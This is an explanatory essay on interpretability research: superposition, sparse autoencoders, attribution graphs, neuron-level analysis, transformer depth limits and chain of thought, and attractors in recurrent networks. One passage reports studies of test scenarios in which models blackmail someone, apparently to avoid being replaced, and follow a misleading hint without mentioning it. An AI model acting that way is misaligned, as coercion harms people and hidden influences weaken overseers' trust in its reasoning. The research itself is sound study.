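Researchers usually gave up on neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is the most natural computational unit but not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

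Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates the idea with pairs of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but the 512 neurons in the small model Anthropic studied form 130,816.

A smaller example shows the cost. Suppose a network has to store the strengths of three features, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, in a vector with two coordinates. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

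$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The stored vector is $x = f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3$. The network reads feature $i$ back by taking the dot product $d_i \cdot x$ and setting negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and $-\tfrac12$ with the other two, which gives the following results.

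| Stored strengths | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The scheme recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two features of equal strength are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when one is much weaker than the other, it can lose the weaker one entirely. Three features of equal strength cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 3 cases out of 10,000.

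The two coordinates are confusing when viewed separately. The second equals $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(f_2 - f_3)$, so it is positive for one feature and negative for another that may be unrelated. Prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity are hard to interpret for a similar reason, but their mixing helps a readout compute, whereas here it only lets more features fit into two coordinates.

### From features to attribution graphs

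If superposition hides the features, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

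Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example above, an SAE could use $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as its features. When one feature is active, it would rebuild the vector exactly, but for (1, 1, 0) it would recover only half of it. If the SAE had room for a fourth feature, training might well add one for that pair, even though the network stores no such feature. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the size of the SAE and on the penalty $\lambda$.

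Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream introduced enough error to make its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which makes the predictions even worse.

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP. It receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output through sparse features, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and ask which features caused which. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

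In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They ran the model on the prompt and fixed every attention weight at the value it took in that run.
2. They replaced the MLPs with transcoder features, and added an error node for whatever part of an MLP's output the features missed.
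3. With attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one was its activation times a constant. They traced these effects back from the predicted token and discarded the weak ones.

For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path in the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

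Without the error nodes, the team's best transcoder for an 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error nodes makes the graph match the model exactly, but only because they supply everything the features missed. An error node has no inputs in the graph, so the tracing stops there. The graph also treats attention weights as fixed, so it shows that a head moved information between two tokens but not why the head attended to them. In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by their own judgement, the team gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs showed only part of what the model did.

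### The return to neurons

Analyzing a model's own neurons introduces no reconstruction error, because the neurons do the model's computing. They would be better units of analysis than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features if people could understand them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs, which removed one reason for preferring SAEs. The paper also introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

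In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the view he now rejects, because he and Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads the combination. The network's most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with him.

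In his best experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with some ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons become polysemantic because a network has too few of them, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is evidence against superposition in that network, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons were interpretable, and a language model has far more to store.

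For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent transformers, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, so its activation can be positive or negative. Counting the signs separately makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. The second coordinate in the example of three features would also count as clean by this method.

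Cammarata contrasts his 90% figure with two from 2023. Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions all changed between those studies and his, so nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from better neurons. He warns that the 90% depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He attributes most such cases to neurons extending what they respond to during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

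Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested neurons more formally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many small "experts" and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in each forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated token by token, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This result covers only strong activations, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

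In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its effect can be simple even when its triggers are not. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron fires both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The link between these inputs is the name "John", which the neuron adds in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

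To interpret the added vectors, they used a tool called the J-lens. It builds on a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap report three findings:

- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
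- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs from one layer to another.
- It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

In prefrontal cortex, mixed selectivity and distributed information often occur together. In these language models, facts are distributed across neurons, but the neurons' contributions are seldom mixed. The argument from neuroscience therefore applies only in part, because no single neuron holds a fact, but single neurons are usually meaningful alone. The "John" neuron is still somewhat ambiguous, since other neurons are needed to tell which John its activation refers to.

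The neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what triggers them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

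### How many neurons an explanation needs

A model can have understandable neurons and still use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each model had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts).

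| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes the expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In inneratom-ai's count, which included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all neurons are ranked together. The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens they received. It is not yet known whether this happens in Goodfire's model.

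A person can't hold in mind an explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for one token. However, the count covers everything needed for the model's full prediction, including grammar, style and topic. A single behaviour may involve far fewer neurons, as the circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest.

Other replies were about how far Cammarata's conclusions reach. In the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because one could label nearly every neuron and still not know how they work together, much as labeling transistors did not explain the microprocessor.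 Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

Superposition may also exist in one part of a transformer but not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which needs much more compression because every layer's output has to fit into one vector. In the MLPs, she expects the harm from interference to outweigh the benefit of extra storage, and she doubts that correcting the errors would help enough to change this. She also cites a method for splitting a model's parameters into components, which found fewer active components than there are MLP neurons. If she is right, the example of three features in two dimensions describes the residual stream, and researchers who looked for the same thing in neurons were studying the wrong part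 of the model.

### Training a model to have few connections

Developers can also make circuits easier to find by changing how they train the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss.

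Some model behavior has a circuit explanation in the full Sherringtonian sense, in terms of specific neurons and the connections between them. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron fires on any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces.

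The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These results show that how far a transformer spreads a computation depends partly on its training, and that spreading it out takes much less compute. Brains may distribute activity for a similar reason, but researchers can't test this by retraining a brain with fewer synapses.

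### Whether a distributed feature belongs to a circuit

A feature from an SAE or a transcoder can involve thousands of neurons. One could call it a population explanation, because it refers to the joint state of many units, or a circuit explanation in different coordinates.

The argument for calling an attribution graph of transcoder features a circuit is that each feature has the same form as a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector to the stream. The graph therefore has everything that a circuit explanation requires. The coordinates of the stream also make no difference to a linear step. If $R$ is a rotation, a model could store $Rx$ instead of $x$ and use the weights $WR^{\top}$ instead of $W$, and the result would be the same because $WR^{\top}Rx = Wx$. Such a relabelling should not turn one kind of explanation into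 another.

On the other hand, researchers find SAE features from patterns of activity across many texts, without examining the model's connections, much as neuroscientists do when they find directions in neural space. The connections in an attribution graph belong to the replacement model, and the original model has no separate part that computes each feature. A different SAE may also divide the same activity into different features. On this view, the space of states is stable, and the features are one way of describing it.

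Whether an explanation counts as a circuit explanation depends on which facts it needs. The graph for Dallas needs only the strength of each feature and its effect on the next, so it is a circuit explanation even though its parts are spread over many neurons. Suppose instead that a model stored the days of the week around a circle and worked out "three days after Monday" by moving along it. An explanation would then have to mention the circle, which is a property of the space rather than of any single direction in it. According to a 2024 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, most mechanistic interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, like this one, as long as features still combine linearly. If they don't, the methods for finding features lose their basis, and so do the circuits that researchers build from those features.

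## One pass per token, and the loops that remain

To trace a circuit, researchers have to know which activations could have affected which others. In a transformer, they can work out much of this without looking at the weights, because late layers have almost no way to affect early ones. Connected areas of the brain usually send signals both ways, which makes it harder to tell what caused what.

### Which activations can affect which

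Suppose the MLP in layer 20 of a 32-layer model computes something useful at token 100. Layers 21 to 32 can use the result at that token, since it stays in the residual stream, and their attention heads can copy it to later tokens but not to earlier ones. The first 20 layers can't use it at any token, because attention in each layer reads only what earlier layers have written.

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes the one way a result from a later layer can affect earlier layers. The result changes the scores that come out of the last layer, the system uses those scores to pick a token, and that token's embedding enters layer 1 in the next forward pass. This route is unavailable while the model reads a prompt, because the prompt already contains the next token.

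The route also carries little information. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Most tokens carry much less than 17 bits. For example, a token that the preceding text makes 90% likely adds only about 0.15 bits.

Each layer needs the output of the one before it, so a pass takes 32 sequential steps, one per layer. A longer prompt doesn't add steps, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Writing a 2,000-token answer takes 64,000 sequential steps, but the emitted tokens can carry at most 34,000 bits back to the first layer over the whole answer, about half the number of bits in one residual stream vector.

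### Stored keys and values

Late layers can also use information from earlier passes that doesn't fit in those 17 bits. An attention head computes a key and a value from each token's stream. It uses the key to determine how much attention the token gets, and the value is the information it copies. The system stores the keys and values so that later passes can read them without recomputing them. A 32-layer model whose keys and values are each as wide as its 4,096-coordinate stream stores about 262,000 numbers per token, though many models save space by sharing keys and values among heads.

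This store is large, but it doesn't create a loop. Layer 21 computes its keys and values from what the first 20 layers wrote, and only layer 21 reads them. The model never revises an entry after reading later text. The entries depend only on the tokens so far, so deleting the whole store and running the model on the same text again would produce the same numbers, apart from rounding.

The store can still contain things that a reader of the text would not see. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the planned word had an effect only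 when they did it at the line break. The plan also influenced words in the middle of the line, so the model was steering towards the rhyme. The team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

A model can therefore plan ahead without a loop, by storing information at one token that it can use at later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why a model might do this. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the current token. In "breadcrumbs", the computation that helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones.

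They tested this by training some models so that errors at later tokens could not change how the model processed earlier ones. In an artificial task, the model received random numbers $x$ and usually had to repeat the current one, but occasionally had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute the sine of each number in advance, even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time and would never use about 90% of those sines. Its error, scaled for how rarely the sum came up, was 0.096, against 1.10 for the model with restricted training. On natural language, the restriction worsened small models' performance only slightly, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The effect grew with model size, however, and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

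Because information flows only one way through the layers, a model can fail when it finishes the first step of a problem too late. In the Dallas example, if the model identifies Texas only in a late layer, the computation may already have passed the layers that store the capital. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) in which inserting such late results into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

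### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory describes these limits more generally. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. (These are circuits in the engineering sense, not circuit explanations.) The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates in which, as the input gets longer, the number of gates grows at most polynomially and the longest path from input to output stays the same length.

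If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores numbers with about $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of length $n$, everything it can decide in one pass lies in TC⁰. This can be proved by replacing each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages over up to $n$ tokens, which requires counting, and majority gates can count at constant depth. A fixed number of such layers still has constant depth. If the number of bits of precision is also fixed, the majority gates are unnecessary and the transformer falls into the smaller class AC⁰.

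Most complexity theorists expect that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions lie outside TC⁰, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it. So although the theorem places one-pass transformers in that class, claims that they can't solve particular problems usually depend on an unproved assumption.

A common example is tracking the order of five cups through $N$ shuffles. Under a standard assumption, no fixed number of layers can do this for every $N$, and the number of layers has to grow at least in proportion to $\log N$. But a network can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each layer did one round of combining, 32 layers would be enough for about four billion shuffles. The theorem is therefore not much of an obstacle to a large model on this task. It matters more for problems where nobody knows how to combine the steps in parallel.

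Small trained models struggle even with short sequences. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on up to 16 shuffles. With eight times the normal amount of training, the models could track six shuffles but were guessing by 12. The team then sent more information back to the first layer of a model of the same depth by feeding in its whole distribution over possible next tokens along with the token itself. Trained one step at a time, this model solved every length up to 16. Another model, trained on that model's feedback states, reached 96% accuracy on 32 shuffles and 65% on 64.

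Standard models lack such feedback partly because it slows training. A transformer normally processes all the tokens of a training text at once, but with feedback it has to process them one at a time. In 2020, *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* proposed a design in which every layer could read the results of all layers at past tokens. Tirosh and colleagues avoid the slowdown by taking the feedback from another model's predictions during training. Other developers apply the same block of layers several times within a pass.

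### How chain of thought adds depth

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, gives an ordinary transformer a loop. In the cup example, the model can write down the current order after every shuffle. Each of the 120 orders needs only 7 bits, so it fits easily into one token, and the next pass only has to apply one more shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that chain of thought lets transformers of fixed depth solve problems of this kind. In its experiments on four arithmetic problems, transformers succeeded on the three inherently serial ones only with chain of thought.

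How much it adds depends on the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta give these results for an input of length $n$:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
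| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The two middle results with exact or near-exact limits, for about $n$ and polynomially many tokens, come from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. A transformer can't change a token that it has already written, so it can't keep an up-to-date copy of the tape. It keeps a log instead, in which each entry records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer does three things:

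1. It adds up all the moves so far to get the position.
2. It finds the most recent entry at which the machine was in the same place.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The linear and polynomial results also assume an idealised form of attention that averages over only the best-matching tokens. Still, the proofs establish that the limits of a single pass don't apply to a model that can write as much as it needs.

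### Cycles when output becomes input

When a model's output becomes its next input, the text can settle into a repeating cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The wording began to alternate, so that each version resembled the one from two rounds before. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster used "in this way" and "safeguard" in one round, "in this manner" and "protection" in the next, and then switched back.

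They measured this by comparing each text with the text two rounds earlier, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For English sentences the average was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the cycle was particularly strong in the larger Qwen2.5-72B. A text that has stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Better evidence is that, when all the rounds were compared with one another, odd rounds resembled other odd rounds and even rounds resembled other even rounds.

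The alternation persisted when the researchers switched randomly among four prompts or among four models, so it doesn't depend on one set of weights. But their procedure encouraged it, because in each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. They found similar scores, from 0.65 to 0.87, for other tasks that a model can roughly undo, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth. In translation, alternating between two languages is part of the task, so the only surprising result is how little the text changes within each language.

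Such a cycle is a real attractor in the space of texts. Nothing inside the network has settled, because every round consists of ordinary passes from the first layer to the last. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether activations have attractors, which researchers have to test separately.

### Loops and fast feedforward vision in the brain

The brain's own connections form loops. According to *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, an area of the neocortex that receives connections from another area almost always sends connections back, and neurons within an area also excite and inhibit one another. The same is true of the ventral stream, the series of visual areas that supports object recognition, where every feedforward connection comes with at least one other connection, according to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*.

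Loops can also keep activity going after its cause has gone. When a monkey has to remember a picture through a delay, some neurons in its prefrontal cortex keep firing, and a common explanation is that they excite one another. A transformer retrieves information about an earlier token from stored keys and values, which persist without continuing activity.

But some of what brains do looks like a single pass. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* reports that humans and macaques can recognise objects accurately when they see an image for less than 100 milliseconds. Researchers can also decode an object's identity from the first responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last area of the ventral stream. This suggests that most of the processing happens in one pass from the eye upwards. But a fast response can still involve a loop, because feedback can reach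 the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*.

Kar and colleagues (2019) looked for images where the loops matter. They showed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object to monkeys, humans and AlexNet, an image network without loops. Primates did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about as well as AlexNet on 149 "control" images.

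The team then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and measured when a linear readout of the activity became as accurate as the monkeys. This typically took 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. The neurons began responding equally early to both kinds of image, so a slower start does not explain the extra 30 milliseconds. Matching the images for contrast and similar properties reduced the gap only to about 24 milliseconds.

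AlexNet's activations predicted 44% of the explainable variance in the early IT responses but less than 20% later on. Part of this drop may come from the method, because the later measurements used only images that took at least that long to solve, including many that AlexNet gets wrong. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better than AlexNet, and so did a shallow network with loops. Kar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that extra layers can replace extra passes through a loop. The delay alone therefore shows that the brain needed more processing, but not that it reused the same neurons.

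Two experiments that disrupted processing make loops more likely. In the first, Kar and colleagues showed a scrambled image immediately after the test image, which is thought to disrupt feedback. This hurt performance more on challenge images than on control images when the test image had appeared for 34 to 167 milliseconds, but not when it had appeared for 267 milliseconds. In the second, described in *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections*, Kar and James DiCarlo switched off part of monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The monkeys became worse at recognizing images whose identity emerged late in IT, but barely worse at those whose identity emerged early. Since prefrontal cortex is not on the direct path from the eye to IT, feedback is the natural explanation.

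### Explaining one token and explaining an answer

Within a forward pass, "upstream" has an exact meaning. Layer 5 at token 100 can affect layer 20 at the same token, but not the reverse, so the causal graph has no cycles. In the brain's ventral stream, the inferotemporal cortex receives signals from the area before it and sends signals back, so each is upstream of the other. Treating every neuron at every millisecond as a separate part would remove the cycles, but nobody can record a cortex in enough detail to fill in that graph. This is one reason neuroscientists might describe a population's joint state instead, and it doesn't apply to a single pass of a transformer.

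When a transformer writes, each token it produces becomes input for the next. An attribution graph from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* covers only one token, so a 2,000-token answer would need 2,000 graphs, and in most of them the important inputs would be tokens the model wrote itself. Tokens are also picked partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning. If a model solves a problem in several hundred steps, a perfect circuit for the last token might show only that the model copied the result from the line above.

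Bogdan, Macar and colleagues therefore analyse reasoning sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They find that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those where the model plans or backtracks. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that even this requires many samples. They cut a chain of thought just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the outcomes with and without that sentence. A model often brings back a deleted idea later, so they also count how many times they have to remove it before it stops reappearing.

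They applied this to test scenarios in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. Someone who read a single transcript might have concluded the opposite. Handwritten replacement sentences had little effect compared with sentences the model produced itself, so careless editing can make the reasoning look less important than it is.

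The written reasoning also omits some influences on the answer. When Macar and colleagues gave a model a misleading hint, it sometimes followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the start of the reasoning from these cases into a prompt without the hint, and the more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint had gradually biased many small decisions, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

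Researchers can use activations to recover some of what the written reasoning leaves out. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) found that activations are a better predictor than the text of which steps matter, even before the model has written the later steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often settles on its answer in a single step, well before it stops reasoning. Detecting this point in the activations and stopping the model there shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy.

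A graph of which sentences depend on which others has named parts and causal links, like a circuit, but its parts are pieces of text rather than units of the network. It isn't a population explanation either, since it doesn't describe a space of activations. One way to connect the sentences to the network is to trace circuits at selected tokens and build a compact graph of features for each sentence, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does. Links between those graphs would have to include the stored keys and values as well as the words, or they would miss a plan like the one for "rabbit".

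## Attractor analysis in recurrent networks and across transformer layers

Repeatedly paraphrased text can fall into cycles, but these cycles don't show whether anything settles inside the network. This matters for the argument from neuroscience because Barack and Krakauer's version of the population view includes basins of attraction, which require states that settle. Researchers have a standard way to look for such states in recurrent networks, which apply the same update rule to their state at every time step.

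### How to find fixed points

The function $F$ maps each state $x$ of the network to the next state, $F(x)$. A fixed point is a state with $F(x) = x$, and it is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. Running the network until its state stops changing will often find an attractor. This doesn't work for saddles, which are fixed points that nearby states approach along most directions and move away from along a few. Saddles are worth finding because they lie on the borders between the regions that lead to different attractors, where a small difference in the state determines which attractor the network reaches.

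Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a search that finds every kind of fixed point. They wrote it for networks that change continuously, but it carries over easily to networks that update in steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and collect states that it passes through.
2. Starting from many of these states, adjust $x$ to minimise $q(x) = \tfrac12 |F(x) - x|^2$. This is half the squared distance that the state would move in one update, so it is zero only at a fixed point.
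3. At each minimum, compute the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each coordinate of $x$ on each coordinate of $F(x)$. Close to the minimum, this matrix is a good approximation to the whole network.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. Each one is the factor by which a displacement in a particular direction grows or shrinks per update. If all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the fixed point is stable. If some are larger, states escape along those directions.

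The rule $x \to \tanh(2x)$ is a network with a single unit. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957, where it stays. By symmetry, a negative starting value leads to −0.957. The rule also leaves 0 unchanged, so it has three fixed points. With only one unit, the Jacobian is the slope of the function, $2(1 - \tanh^2(2x))$. The slope is 2 at zero, so a small displacement from zero doubles with each update. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each update. Running the rule from 0.1 therefore leads away from 0, but minimising $q$ from any start between −0.44 and 0.44 leads to 0.

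Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Brief pulses could set each bit to +1 or −1. Searching from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used the saddles, they gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit. The state came closer to a saddle until the pulse was strong enough to push it across to the new memory.

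A minimum of $q$ can also be a slow point, where the state moves very slowly. In another network, which had to average the last two pulses, Sussillo and Barak found a surface of slow points that held the two values. States on the surface drifted over 1,000 seconds, but a typical run of the task took only about 30 seconds. Training only pushes a network to hold values for as long as its task requires.

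### A line attractor for sentiment

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language. Its main example was an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to keep information over long sequences, trained to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. The activity of single units looked uninterpretable, but two or three principal components, the directions in which the network's states varied most, accounted for about 90% of the variance.

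With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a curve. The network had formed a line attractor, which works like the ring attractor in the fly's compass except that its stable states lie along a line. A word like "delicious" moves the state towards one end and "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words have little effect. The state's position along the line at the end of the review determines the answer.

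The eigenvalues show how long the network remembers a word. If a direction has eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $k$ words later a word's effect in that direction has changed by a factor of $\lambda^k$. This corresponds to a time constant of

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

words, the time it takes the effect to fall to 37%. The slowest direction, which ran along the line, had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. The average review has 175 words, so by its end the first word keeps about 84% of its effect in the slowest direction and 17% in the next two.

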